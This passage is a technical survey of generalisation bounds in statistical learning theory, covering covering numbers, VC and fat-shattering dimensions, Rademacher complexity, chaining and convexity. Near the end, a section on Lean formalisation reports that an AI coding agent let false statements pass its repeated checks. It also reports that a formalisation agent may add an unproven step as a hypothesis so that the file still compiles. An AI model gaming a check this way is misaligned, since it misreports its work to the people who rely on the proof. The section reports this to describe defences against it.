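Musayeva (2019), in *Generalization Performance of Margin Multi-category Classifiers*, traces the first covering-number bounds of this kind to David Pollard. The proof above follows Mendelson, in *A Few Notes on Statistical Learning Theory*. (Mendelson prints 4 in place of 8, but the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality contributes an extra factor of 2.)

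To apply the bound to thresholds with the zero-one loss, we rescale the loss from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. For a gap of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the cover then needs 41 balls and the bound requires about 28,100 examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires only 185 for a single function, and most of the increase comes from the constant 128. But the bound is still finite, whereas a supremum-norm cover could not give a finite number of examples.

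For a Lipschitz loss, it is enough to cover the predictors on the sample, for the same reason as in Theorem B.

### From the VC dimension to a covering number

A finite VC dimension d guarantees small empirical covers. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of yes/no functions with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n ≥ d points. The entropy on the sample is then at most d ln(en/d), which grows much more slowly than n, so the symmetrised bound tends to zero.

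We can also remove the dependence on n. Take D functions from the class that pairwise disagree on more than a fraction ε of the sample, and draw t of the sample points at random. A given pair agrees on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If t is about (2/ε) ln D, the expected number of pairs that agree throughout is below 1, so some choice of t points distinguishes all D functions. The Sauer–Shelah lemma applied to those t points gives

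D ≤ (et/d)^d, with t about (2/ε) ln D

and solving for D shows that D is at most of order ((1/ε) ln(1/ε))^d, with a constant that depends on d. Mendelson credits this argument to Richard Dudley, and reports that David Haussler later removed the logarithm with a much harder proof. The covering number is then at most Cd(4e)^d (1/ε)^d for an absolute constant C, whatever the sample. In the L2 distance on the sample the power is 2d instead of d, because the squared L2 distance between two yes/no functions is the fraction of points on which they disagree.

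Pollard's version of the argument applies to classes of functions with values in [0, 1] and pseudo-dimension d. It pairs each random point with a random threshold between 0 and 1. If two functions differ by more than ε on average, the threshold falls between their values at that point with probability greater than ε. The rest of the proof is the same and bounds the covering number by 2((2e/ε) ln(2e/ε))^d.

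The VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension are thus used to bound a covering number. For yes/no classes of VC dimension d, the resulting sample size is of order (1/ε²)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

### The dimension that matters for real-valued functions

A finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence but not necessary. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues give an example in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*: the class of all functions on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e^(−x). If the threshold at each x lies between 0 and e^(−x), functions in the class realise every pattern of values above and below the thresholds on any finite set of integers, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. But for functions to lie γ above and γ below a threshold at x, their range there must be at least 2γ, which requires x ≤ ln(1/(2γ)). The fat-shattering dimension at scale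 γ is the number of positive integers that satisfy this inequality, which is 3 at scale 0.01 and 6 at scale 0.001.

The main theorem of "Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability" (Alon et al., 1997) is that, for a class of functions with values in [0, 1], uniform convergence holds under every distribution, with the same sample size for all of them, if and only if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0.

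The theorem also has a version for a single scale. If the dimension is finite at scale γ, then a large enough sample brings all gaps below 24γ. If it is infinite at scale γ, then for every sample size some distribution produces gaps arbitrarily close to γ or larger. For an accuracy of 0.1, a finite dimension at a scale of about 0.004 is therefore enough, even if the dimension is infinite at finer scales.

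The proof rounds the function values to a grid and generalises the Sauer–Shelah lemma to functions with finitely many values. It measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference on the sample. With this distance, the entropy for n points either grows at most like (ln n)² at every radius or grows linearly in n at some radius. Alon and colleagues conjectured that (ln n)² could be reduced to ln n. Mendelson reports a result of Roman Vershynin that comes close, reducing it to (ln n)^(1+a) for any a > 0.

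If the distance is instead an average over the sample, the bound doesn't depend on n at all. The covering number is at most (2/ε) raised to a constant times the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to ε. According to Mendelson, the sample size is then of order

(1/ε²) · [ d ln(2/ε) + ln(8/δ) ], where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/8

For the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], d is 1 + ⌊4/ε⌋, so the sample size grows like 1/ε³ up to a logarithmic factor. Theorem C gave the same rate for this class.

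Ishaq Aden-Ali and three colleagues found a flaw in the proof of a theorem in Bartlett and Long's 1998 paper on learning real-valued functions. *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023) gives a new proof of the theorem with a better constant.

For a kernel ball, the fat-shattering dimension has a short bound. Suppose that K(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, and that the ball of radius R realises every pattern on k points with margin γ. For any signs s₁, …, s_k, let f be the function for this pattern and g the function for the opposite pattern. Then sᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) ≥ 2γ at each point. In a kernel space, the value f(x) is the inner product of f with the function K(x, ·). Adding up the k inequalities and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

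2γk ≤ 2R · ‖s₁K(x₁, ·) + … + s_kK(x_k, ·)‖

For random signs, the squared norm on the right has mean k, so some choice of signs makes the norm at most √k. Hence k ≤ (R/γ)². With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, k is at most 100, whatever the dimension of the inputs. The radius R therefore takes the place of the VC dimension, and it enters the bound only through the ratio R/γ.

### One parameter can be too many

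The one-parameter family sin(wx), already mentioned for its infinite VC dimension, is too large to learn even on [0, 1] if w can be any positive number. Take the points 1/8, 1/64, 1/512 and so on, up to 8^(−k). To obtain a given pattern, set cᵢ = 1 where we want a positive value and cᵢ = 5 where we want a negative one, and let

w = 2π(c₁ + 8c₂ + 64c₃ + … + 8^(k−1)c_k)

At the i-th point, the terms after cᵢ contribute whole turns, so they don't change the sine. The term cᵢ contributes 1/8 or 5/8 of a turn, and the earlier terms add less than 1/11 of a turn. The sine is therefore above 0.7 or below −0.7, as required. Since k is arbitrary, even the fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.7 is infinite. Unlike kernel balls, which realise all patterns only with shrinking margins, this class realises them with a large, constant margin, so switching to a Lipschitz loss doesn't help.

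An upper limit on w makes the covering number of the class sin(wx) finite. If w lies in [0, W], then |sin(wx) − sin(w′x)| ≤ |w − w′| for every x in [0, 1], so W/(2ε) balls, rounded up, cover the class in the supremum norm. For W = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 this is 50,000 balls, with an entropy of only 10.8. The limit also makes the VC dimension finite. As w increases from 0 to W, the sign at each point changes at most W/π times, so k points can have at most 1 + kW/π sign patterns. For W = 1,000 that number is smaller than 2^k once k reaches 12, so the VC dimension is at most 11. The class has the same number of parameters with or without the limit, so the difference comes from the parameter's range.

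### Margins and the size of the weights

The same question arises for neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that for networks of threshold units, it is enough for the number of examples to be roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the permitted error. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, notes that such results suggest the number of examples should grow at least linearly with the number of adjustable parameters, and proposes using the size of the weights instead of their number.

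The conference version of this work, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, states the central bound. Let the labels be ±1, fix a margin γ between 0 and 1, and let d be the fat-shattering dimension of H at scale γ/16. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

classification error of f < (fraction of training examples with the wrong sign or with |f(x)| < γ) + √( (2/n) · [ d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ) ] )

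The first term counts an example as correct only if the network classifies it correctly by a clear margin. The second term contains neither the VC dimension nor the number of weights.

Training on the squared loss tends to make the first term small. For example, if the labels are ±1 and the average squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the training examples can have an output with the wrong sign or an absolute value below 0.5, because each such example has a squared error of at least 0.25.

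A bound on the size of a network's weights can replace a bound on their number. Consider a network with one hidden layer and output w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each hidden unit fᵢ has values between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of the wᵢ add up to at most A. Suppose they add up to exactly A. Draw k hidden units at random, choosing unit i with probability |wᵢ|/A, and average the corresponding functions sign(wᵢ)·A·fᵢ. The expected value of this average is the network's output, and its variance at each input is at most A²/k. So some selection of k units approximates the network to within A/√k in the L2 distance on the sample. With A = 10 and an accuracy of 0.5, 400 units are enough, whether the network has a thousand hidden units or a billion. A cover therefore only has to approximate combinations of at most 400 units. Bartlett attributes this approximation lemma to Maurey and uses it to show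 that the fat-shattering dimension is of order A²p/γ² for a network with p inputs, up to logarithms. This holds for any number of hidden units, even if the VC dimension is infinite.

Bartlett presents the result as a plausible explanation of why large networks generalise, and as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small during training. It explains well how generalisation can be possible with few examples per weight, but it is weak as a numerical guarantee. With d = 100 and a million examples, the second term is still about 0.29. The dependence on depth is also severe. If the weights entering each unit of an l-layer network have absolute values adding up to at most A, the bound on the dimension contains the factor (cA)^(l(l+1)) for some constant c. With five layers the exponent is 30, so small weights help only if they are small enough to stop this factor from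 becoming large.

Classifiers with more than two categories usually compute one score per category and choose the category with the highest score. The margin is then half the difference between the correct category's score and the best of the others. Guermeur (2017), in *Lp-norm Sauer-Shelah Lemma for Margin Multi-category Classifiers*, shows that covers for the C score functions yield a cover for the margins whose size is at most the product of their sizes, so its entropy is at most the sum of their entropies. The radius stays the same if we measure distance by the largest difference on the sample, but with the L2 distance each score function needs a cover whose radius is smaller by a factor of √C. Musayeva finds that using the largest difference gives a better dependence on the number of categories but a slightly worse dependence on the sample size.

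### Where a finite VC dimension remains necessary

Binary classification with the zero-one loss still needs a finite VC dimension if the guarantee is to hold for every distribution. Mendelson proves this for uniform convergence as follows. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any n there are 2n points on which the class realises every pattern of 0s and 1s. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed on these points. A sample of size n contains at most half of them, and some function in the class equals 1 on the sampled points and 0 on the rest. Its average on the sample is 1 and its expected value is at most 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/2 for every sample.

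This rules out uniform convergence, and a small change to the example rules out learning by any method. If fair coin tosses determine the labels of the 2n points, any prediction at a point outside the sample is wrong with probability 1/2. At least half of the points lie outside the sample, so the expected error, averaged over the labellings, is at least 1/4. Some labelling therefore has an expected error of at least 1/4, even though the class contains a function that makes no errors on it.

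The sign classifiers of a Gaussian kernel ball have infinite VC dimension, so for any sample size n some distributions are hard to learn. The margin bound still holds for these distributions, but it is too large to guarantee a low error. A ball of radius R realises every pattern with margin γ on at most (R/γ)² points, so if 2n is larger than this, some labellings force every function in the ball below the margin on at least one point. In the hard examples, either many training points miss the margin or n is too small for the bound's second term to be useful. Bartlett adds that for methods that use only the proportion of misclassified training examples, the VC bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors for some distributions. The margin bound can improve on it because it also uses the magnitude of f(x).

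For predicted probabilities and the squared loss, learnability depends on the fat-shattering dimension instead of the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues show that when the labels are 0 or 1 and the functions in H predict the probability of a 1, H is learnable under every distribution if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale. If it is infinite at scale γ, no method that returns a function in H can guarantee an excess risk below γ²/8.

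The other way to do without a finite VC dimension is to restrict the distribution. Consider the classifiers that answer 1 inside a convex region of the unit square and 0 outside it. For any finite set of points on a circle, the convex hull of a subset contains none of the other points, so the VC dimension is infinite. But suppose the inputs are uniform on the square. Divide the square into m × m cells and approximate each region by the cells that lie entirely inside it. The boundary of a convex region passes through fewer than 8m cells, so the approximation is wrong on an area less than 8/m. There are at most 2^(m²) unions of cells, and they form a finite cover in the average distance under the uniform distribution.

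Because we know the distribution, we can choose this cover before seeing any data. The zero-one risks of two classifiers differ by at most the probability that they disagree. We can therefore pick the union of cells with the fewest errors on the sample and apply the union bound for a finite list. If the inputs are uniform on a circle instead, the convex regions can pick out any finite collection of arcs, so no finite cover exists at small radii and the guarantee no longer holds.

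## How do covering numbers compare with Rademacher complexity?

Most of the covering bounds so far apply the union bound to the centres of a single cover, a step that Mendelson calls "horribly loose". Two centres that lie close together have nearly equal generalisation gaps, so their gaps are large on nearly the same samples. The union bound adds their failure probabilities as if the failures never coincided. A bound based on Rademacher complexity avoids the union bound by treating the largest gap in H as one random quantity. But Rademacher complexity is often hard to calculate, and it is then usually estimated with covering numbers. Chaining gives much better rates for this estimate than a single cover does.

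### The Rademacher bound

Write Rad(H) for the Rademacher complexity, the average of the largest (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over random signs. Suppose the loss takes values in an interval of length b, and let ℓ∘H be the set of loss functions, one for each f in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + 2 E[Rad(ℓ∘H)] + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where E averages over samples. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, prove bounds of this form in two steps. Let Δ be the largest value of L(f) − Lₙ(f) over H. Replacing one example changes Δ by at most b/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity with this property, then shows that Δ exceeds its mean by more than the last term with probability at most δ. Symmetrisation, as in the previous section, bounds the mean by 2 E[Rad(ℓ∘H)], with one term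 for each of the two samples.

Rad(ℓ∘H) also changes by at most b/n when one example changes, so its value on the observed sample is close to its mean. If we enlarge the last term slightly, we can use the observed value in the bound, which then depends on where the observed data lie. However, Rad is difficult to compute because we must maximise over H for given signs, which Bartlett and Mendelson describe as hard for interesting classes.

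Rademacher complexity is a nearly exact measure of the largest gap. For functions with values in [−1, 1], Mendelson shows that the expected largest gap in absolute value is at least half the Rademacher complexity minus 1/(2√n). So if a covering bound on the largest gap is much too large, the covering step is the cause.

### Lipschitz losses

The bound contains the complexity of the losses, while we usually know something about the predictors. If the loss changes by at most Λ times the change in the prediction, the contraction inequality gives

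Rad(ℓ∘H) ≤ Λ · Rad(H)

To prove it, fix every sign except σ₁. Let ℓ₁(t) be the loss on the first example when the prediction is t, and let A(f) be the rest of the signed sum. The average over σ₁ = ±1 of the largest signed sum is half the largest value, over pairs f and g in H, of

ℓ₁(f(x₁)) − ℓ₁(g(x₁)) + A(f) + A(g)

The losses differ by at most Λ|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. Exchanging f and g doesn't change A(f) + A(g), so we can drop the absolute value without changing the maximum. This leaves the same expression with Λt in place of ℓ₁(t). Repeating this for the other examples completes the proof. Bartlett and Mendelson credit the inequality to Ledoux and Talagrand. In their version, which puts an absolute value around the signed sum, the constant is 2Λ.

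The constant Λ is the same as in the covering argument. The zero-one loss has no such constant, but for classifiers with values ±1 it equals (1 − y f(x))/2. Multiplying a random sign by the label y gives another random sign, so the complexity of the losses is exactly Rad(H)/2. The Rademacher argument therefore works for the threshold rules without needing Λ.

### From one cover to a chain of covers

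By Massart's lemma, a finite list of N functions, each with root-mean-square value at most r on the sample, has Rademacher complexity at most r√(2 ln N / n). For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest signed average is at most the sum of N exponentials, each with mean at most exp(λ²r²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ proves the bound.

Now let H be infinite, with every function of root-mean-square value at most r, and measure distances on the sample. Replacing a function by the nearest centre of a cover of radius η changes its signed average by at most η, so

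Rad(H) ≤ η + r √( 2 ln N(H, η) / n )

The second term multiplies the entropy of the fine cover by r, the full size of the functions. But most centres of a fine cover differ only slightly from many other centres.

Chaining uses these small differences. Choose a cover at each of the radii r/2, r/4, r/8, …, r/2^m. For a function f, let f_j be the nearest centre at radius r/2^j, and let f₀ be the zero function. Then

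f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_m − f_(m−1)) + (f − f_m)

The j-th link, f_j − f_(j−1), has length at most 3r/2^j, because both centres are close to f. There are at most N(H, r/2^j)² such links. By Massart's lemma, they contribute at most

6 · (r/2^j) · √( ln N(H, r/2^j) / n )

The remainder f − f_m contributes at most r/2^m. The number of possible links grows rapidly with j, but each cover's entropy now multiplies only the length of its own links.

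The entropy increases as the radius shrinks, so we can compare the sum with the area under a curve. The result is Dudley's entropy integral. For any α between 0 and r/2,

Rad(H) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(H, u)) du, with u running from α to r/2

The cut-off α is the radius at which we stop refining. It is needed when the integral down to zero diverges.

### What chaining gains

Suppose the entropy at radius u grows like u^(−p) on every sample. With a single cover, the two terms of the bound balance at η = n^(−1/(2+p)), which is also the order of the bound. With chaining, the integrand is u^(−p/2). For p < 2 this is integrable down to zero, so the bound is of order 1/√n. For p = 2 the integral grows like ln(1/α), so the bound gains a logarithmic factor. For p > 2 the best cut-off, α = n^(−1/p), gives a bound of the same order. The values below are for n = 10,000 and omit constants.

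| p | Single cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) = 0.046 | n^(−1/2) = 0.010 |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) = 0.100 | (ln n) n^(−1/2) = 0.092 |
| 4 | n^(−1/6) = 0.215 | n^(−1/4) = 0.100 |
| 10 | n^(−1/12) = 0.464 | n^(−1/10) = 0.398 |

The 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] have p = 1, so chaining reduces the number of examples for a gap of ε from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε². On a d-dimensional cube, p = d, and the improvement fades as d grows.

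For p > 2 the chaining rate is essentially the best possible. Suppose each of the n sample points has a fixed threshold and, for every choice of signs, some function in H is at least γ above the threshold at the points with a plus sign and at least γ below it at the points with a minus sign. Then Rad(H) ≥ γ. When the fat-shattering dimension grows like γ^(−p), some sample satisfies this condition with γ of order n^(−1/p), so Rad(H) is at least of that order on that sample.

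Chaining also removes a logarithmic factor for small classes. For a class of VC dimension d, the integral of √(d ln(1/u)) remains finite when taken down to u = 0, and Mendelson obtains a Rademacher complexity of at most a constant times √(d/n), whereas a single cover gives √(d ln n / n).

These gains are in the rates, but the constants in Dudley's integral are large. If the entropy is exactly 1/u and r = 1, the best single cover gives a bound of 3(2n)^(−1/3), which is 0.11 for 10,000 examples. Dudley's integral gives about 17/√n, or 0.17. It gives the smaller bound only beyond about 130,000 examples. At a million examples, the single cover gives 0.024 and Dudley's integral gives 0.017.

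### Where a direct calculation is better

Some spaces allow us to calculate Rademacher complexity without any cover. Let H be the ball of radius R in a kernel space with K(x, x) ≤ κ². As in the bound on its fat-shattering dimension, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Rad(H) = (R/n) · average of ‖σ₁K(x₁, ·) + … + σₙK(xₙ, ·)‖ ≤ (R/n) √( K(x₁, x₁) + … + K(xₙ, xₙ) ) ≤ Rκ/√n

The first inequality holds because the mean norm is at most the square root of the mean squared norm, and the cross terms in the squared norm average to zero. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the space, and for R = κ = 1 and 10,000 examples it is 0.01. Mendelson proves a lower bound of the same order under a mild condition on the kernel.

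A similar calculation works for a subset of a d-dimensional space of functions with values in [−1, 1]. On the sample, the functions form vectors of length at most √n in a subspace of dimension at most d. The projection of the random signs onto that subspace has mean squared length at most d, so Rad(H) ≤ √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this bound is 0.032. Using the volume bound (4/u)¹⁰ on the covering number instead, a single cover gives 0.12 and Dudley's integral gives 0.33. The chaining in Dudley's integral removes the factor ln n, but with these constants it gives a smaller bound than the single cover only when n exceeds 10⁴⁰.

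A smaller complexity does not always mean a smaller sample size, because symmetrisation and contraction each contribute a factor of 2 for the squared loss. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, the direct calculation requires about 8,700 examples for an excess risk of 0.1, while Sutherland's version of the covering argument requires 6,900.

Rademacher complexity has a clearer advantage for convex hulls. For any choice of signs, the signed average of a convex combination of functions is at most the largest signed average among those functions. A space therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as its convex hull, even if the hull has far larger covering numbers. For example, linear predictors w·x with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1 and input coordinates in [−1, 1] form the convex hull of 2d functions, the coordinates and their negatives. Massart's lemma bounds their Rademacher complexity by √(2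 ln(2d)/n), which is 0.039 for a thousand coordinates and 10,000 examples.

### Where covers are better

Covers are easy to combine when functions are composed, as in a deep network. Suppose f̃ is within η₁ of f and g̃ is within η₂ of g in the supremum norm, and g has Lipschitz constant Λ. Then

|g(f(x)) − g̃(f̃(x))| ≤ |g(f(x)) − g(f̃(x))| + |g(f̃(x)) − g̃(f̃(x))| ≤ Λη₁ + η₂

Pairing the centres of the two covers thus gives a cover of the compositions with radius Λη₁ + η₂, and its entropy is the sum of the two entropies. We can repeat this layer by layer. If we measure distances on the sample, the inputs to the second layer depend on f̃, so each f̃ needs its own cover of the second layer, but the entropies still add.

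In a network of ten layers with Λ = 2, an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 2⁹ = 512 before it reaches the output, so the cover for the first layer needs a radius 512 times smaller. If the entropy of a layer is its number of weights times ln(C/η) for some constant C, the smaller radius adds only ln 512 ≈ 6.2 per weight to the entropy.

Contraction, by contrast, applies to functions with a single real output. Bartlett and Mendelson combine it with the convex-hull property to bound the complexity of a two-layer network. Each further layer multiplies the bound by up to 2ΛA, where Λ is now the Lipschitz constant of the activation and A bounds the sum of the absolute weights entering a unit. Even with ΛA = 1, ten further layers can multiply the bound by 1,024. For very wide layers with small weights, the Rademacher bound can still be smaller than the covering bound, because 2ΛA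 doesn't depend on the number of weights. Several norm-based network bounds combine the two approaches by inserting layer-by-layer covers into Dudley's integral.

### How far the two measures determine each other

Dudley's integral bounds complexity from above by entropy. Sudakov's inequality gives a bound in the other direction, most simply when standard normal variables replace the random signs. The resulting average is the Gaussian complexity. In the form stated in *A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture* (2024), the inequality concerns N Gaussian variables whose pairwise distances are at least a, where distance means the standard deviation of the difference. The expected maximum is then at least a constant times a√(ln N). For a hypothesis space this becomes

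Gaussian complexity of H ≥ (c/√n) · ε √(ln N(H, ε)), for every ε > 0

with an absolute constant c. The right-hand side involves one radius, while Dudley's integral adds up the contributions of all radii. Between r and r/√n there are only about ½ log₂ n halvings, so the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of order ln n, apart from a remainder of order r/√n.

The kernel ball shows how this logarithm arises. The direct calculation also bounds its Gaussian complexity by Rκ/√n, so Sudakov's inequality gives ln N(H, ε) ≤ (Rκ/(cε))², which is the borderline case p = 2. Putting this entropy bound into Dudley's integral gives a bound of order Rκ (ln n)/√n, where ln n is about 9 for 10,000 examples.

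Sudakov's inequality can fail by a logarithmic factor for random signs. An example is a class of n functions, each equal to 1 at a different sample point and 0 at the others. Their pairwise distances are √(2/n), and their Gaussian complexity is about √(2 ln n)/n. But a random sign is never larger than 1, so their Rademacher complexity is at most 1/n. Mendelson states the inequality for random signs with an absolute constant, but this example shows that no such constant exists. Bartlett and Mendelson quote a general result that the Gaussian complexity lies between one constant times the Rademacher complexity and another constant times ln n times the Rademacher complexity. Sudakov's inequality therefore holds for random signs with an extra factor of ln n.

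Removing the remaining logarithm requires more than covering numbers. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem gives a quantity that matches the Gaussian complexity up to constants. *Towards a Banach Space Chernoff Bound for Markov Chains via Chaining* (2025) states its definition, which uses finite sets T₀, T₁, T₂, … of functions, where T₀ has one member and T_i has at most 2^(2^i). The total for a function f is the sum over i of 2^(i/2) times the distance from f to T_i. The quantity is the largest total over all f, minimised over the choice of sets. Dudley's integral corresponds to taking the worst function separately at each scale, though the worst function may differ between scales. *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* (2026) gives a new proof of the theorem's lower bound by comparing two estimators of a signal in Gaussian noise. *A Bayesian Proof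 of the Bernoulli Theorem* (2026) treats the counterpart for random signs, which Bednorz and Latała proved in 2014.

### Looking only near the best function

Even a space containing only the constant functions +1 and −1 has Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n, so a bound based on the complexity of the whole space usually cannot fall faster than 1/√n. But with enough data, ERM rarely chooses a function far from the best one. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) therefore measures only the complexity of the functions near the best one.

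The excess loss of f is its loss minus the loss of f_H. Assume the Bernstein condition, that the variance of each excess loss is at most B times its mean. Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on B times the Rademacher complexity of the excess losses with variance at most r. If we know that the excess risk of f̂ is at most r, the variance of its excess loss is at most Br. We then need to consider only the functions that meet this variance bound, and their gaps are of order ψ(r). When ψ(r) is smaller than r, this improves the bound, and we can repeat the step until r reaches the solution r* of ψ(r*) = r*. There is exactly one positive solution if ψ(r) doesn't decrease and ψ(r)/√r doesn't increase with r. Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk by a constant times r*/B, plus a term of order 1/n for the confidence level. The constant is above 700 in one version of their theorem and above 6 in another,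 which also includes scaled-down copies of the excess losses.

In a d-dimensional space, the functions with mean square at most r have Rademacher complexity at most √(dr/n). If B = 1 and we ignore the Lipschitz constant of the loss, r* is d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for the whole space.

For other spaces, Dudley's integral gives ψ. Functions with mean square at most r lie within √r of zero, so the integral only needs to run up to a radius of order √r. If the entropy is u^(−p) with p < 2, the fixed point r* is of order n^(−2/(2+p)). For p = 1 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.002, compared with 0.01 from chaining over the whole space.

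The entropy in the integral can also be local, based only on the number of balls needed to cover the part of H within √r of the best function. In d dimensions the local entropy is at most d ln(4√r/u), and the integral is proportional to √(dr). With the global entropy, d ln(4/u), the integral has an extra logarithm. Bartlett and colleagues obtain a rate of d ln(n/d)/n for classes of VC dimension d when the loss is nonnegative and some function has zero loss.

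All of this depends on the Bernstein condition, which can fail for the squared loss when H is not convex. (Offset Rademacher complexity, a variant for such cases, subtracts a quadratic term instead of restricting the set.)

### Machine-checked proofs

Textbook proofs of these results usually skip some technical conditions. For example, the largest gap over an uncountable space may not be measurable, and Mendelson explicitly omits this issue. The proof assistant Lean checks every step before accepting a theorem, so the theorem's statement has to include such conditions.

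Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, first posted in March 2025, prove the Rademacher bound in this form. If |f(x)| ≤ b for every function in the class, then

Prob( largest gap ≥ 2 E[Rad] + ε ) ≤ exp( −nε² / (2b²) )

Here both the gap and Rad include absolute values. The theorem covers countable classes, as well as classes whose parameters lie in a separable space (one with a countable dense subset), provided that each f(x) depends continuously on the parameters. Networks with bounded outputs and real-valued weights can satisfy this, whereas an earlier formal bound by Bagnall and Stewart allowed only finitely many parameter values. Sonoda and colleagues also prove the bounds for linear predictors with a limit on the sum of the squared or absolute weights, and they prove Dudley's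 integral bound with the same constants 4 and 12 as above. They leave contraction for Lipschitz losses to future work, so a user has to bound the complexity of the losses by other means.

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (February 2026) released a library of about 30,000 lines, written with an AI coding agent over about 500 supervised hours. Its version of Dudley's theorem applies to any sub-Gaussian process, meaning an indexed family of random variables in which the difference between any two has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian whose standard deviation is proportional to the distance between their indices. The bound has constant 12√2, and its integral runs down to zero and must be finite. The library also contains a proof that a function of independent standard normal variables with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)).

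Zhang and colleagues combine these theorems with local entropy to bound the error of least squares under Gaussian noise. H must contain the true function and be star-shaped around it, meaning that H also contains the line segment from the true function to every other function in H. This condition is weaker than convexity. For linear regression with noise variance σ² and inputs of rank k, the mean squared error is at most a constant times σ²k/n with high probability. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most R, the rate is R√(ln d / n). Both results bound the error at the sample inputs, and extending them to new inputs requires a further textbook result.

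Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the intended one. Zhang and colleagues report three false statements that survived repeated checks by the AI agent until humans constructed counterexamples. One was a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε) that does not follow from finite covering numbers. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. An agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an extra hypothesis, and the file still compiles. Their system therefore compares every hypothesis with the source text.

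## What does a convex hypothesis space buy, and what is lost without it?

For the squared loss, the sample size in Theorem C grows like 1/ε², apart from the entropy. If H is convex, this factor falls to 1/ε, because only one function in H minimises the expected loss, and any function whose expected loss is nearly as small lies close to it. Without convexity, two very different functions can have almost equal expected losses, and it takes many examples to tell which is better.

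### The obtuse-angle inequality

Write r(f) = L(f) − L(f_H) for the excess risk of f. Cucker and Smale prove that if H is convex and f_H exists, then every f in H satisfies

E(f − f_H)² ≤ r(f)

where E averages over the distribution P. To see this, move from f_H towards f. For 0 < λ ≤ 1 the function f_λ = f_H + λ(f − f_H) lies in H, because H is convex. Expanding the square gives

L(f_λ) − L(f_H) = 2λ · E[(f_H(x) − y)(f(x) − f_H(x))] + λ² · E(f − f_H)²

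The left side is never negative, since f_H has the smallest expected loss in H. Dividing by λ and letting λ tend to zero shows that the first expectation on the right can't be negative either. Setting λ = 1 then gives the inequality.

Geometrically, f_H is the point of H nearest to the regression function in the L2(P) distance. The directions from f_H to the regression function and to f form an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that f_H is unique. If f also has the smallest expected loss, then r(f) = 0, so f and f_H agree at almost every input.

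The inequality does not hold in reverse. *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss* (Shamir, 2014) gives an example in which x and y always equal 1 and the predictors are wx with w between −1/2 and 1/2. The best predictor has w = 1/2. At w = 0.4, the squared distance to the best predictor is 0.01, but the excess risk is 0.11.

The argument does not need full convexity. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) assumes only that the midpoint of f and f_H never has a smaller expected loss than f_H. For the squared loss, the expected loss at the midpoint is the average of L(f) and L(f_H) minus a quarter of E(f − f_H)². The assumption therefore gives E(f − f_H)² ≤ 2r(f), which is weaker than the bound for convex spaces only by a factor of 2.

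Cucker and Smale also point out that convexity is not needed when the regression function lies in H. The regression function is then f_H, and r(f) equals E(f − f_H)² exactly. This holds, for example, when the labels are the output of a function in H plus bounded, mean-zero noise that is independent of the input.

### Theorem C*

The factorisation in the proof of Theorem B bounds the absolute value of the excess loss of f at any pair (x, y) by 2M|f(x) − f_H(x)|. The variance of the excess loss is therefore at most 4M² · E(f − f_H)², which is at most 4M² · r(f), so the Bernstein condition holds with constant B = 4M².

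As in the local argument of the previous section, a function with a small excess risk r then has fluctuations of only about √(Br/n) on n examples. ERM can select this function over f_H only if the fluctuation is at least about r, so r is at most about B/n. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) organises many proofs of ERM rates around this kind of comparison.

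The condition in *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) also covers intermediate cases. It bounds the mean square of the excess loss by B · r(f)^β, with β between 0 and 1. The same comparison gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), which is 1/n for β = 1 and approaches 1/√n as β tends to 0.

For a compact, convex H with errors bounded by M, Cucker and Smale's Theorem C* is

Prob( L(f̂) − L(f_H) > ε ) ≤ N(H, ε/(24M)) exp( −nε / (288M²) )

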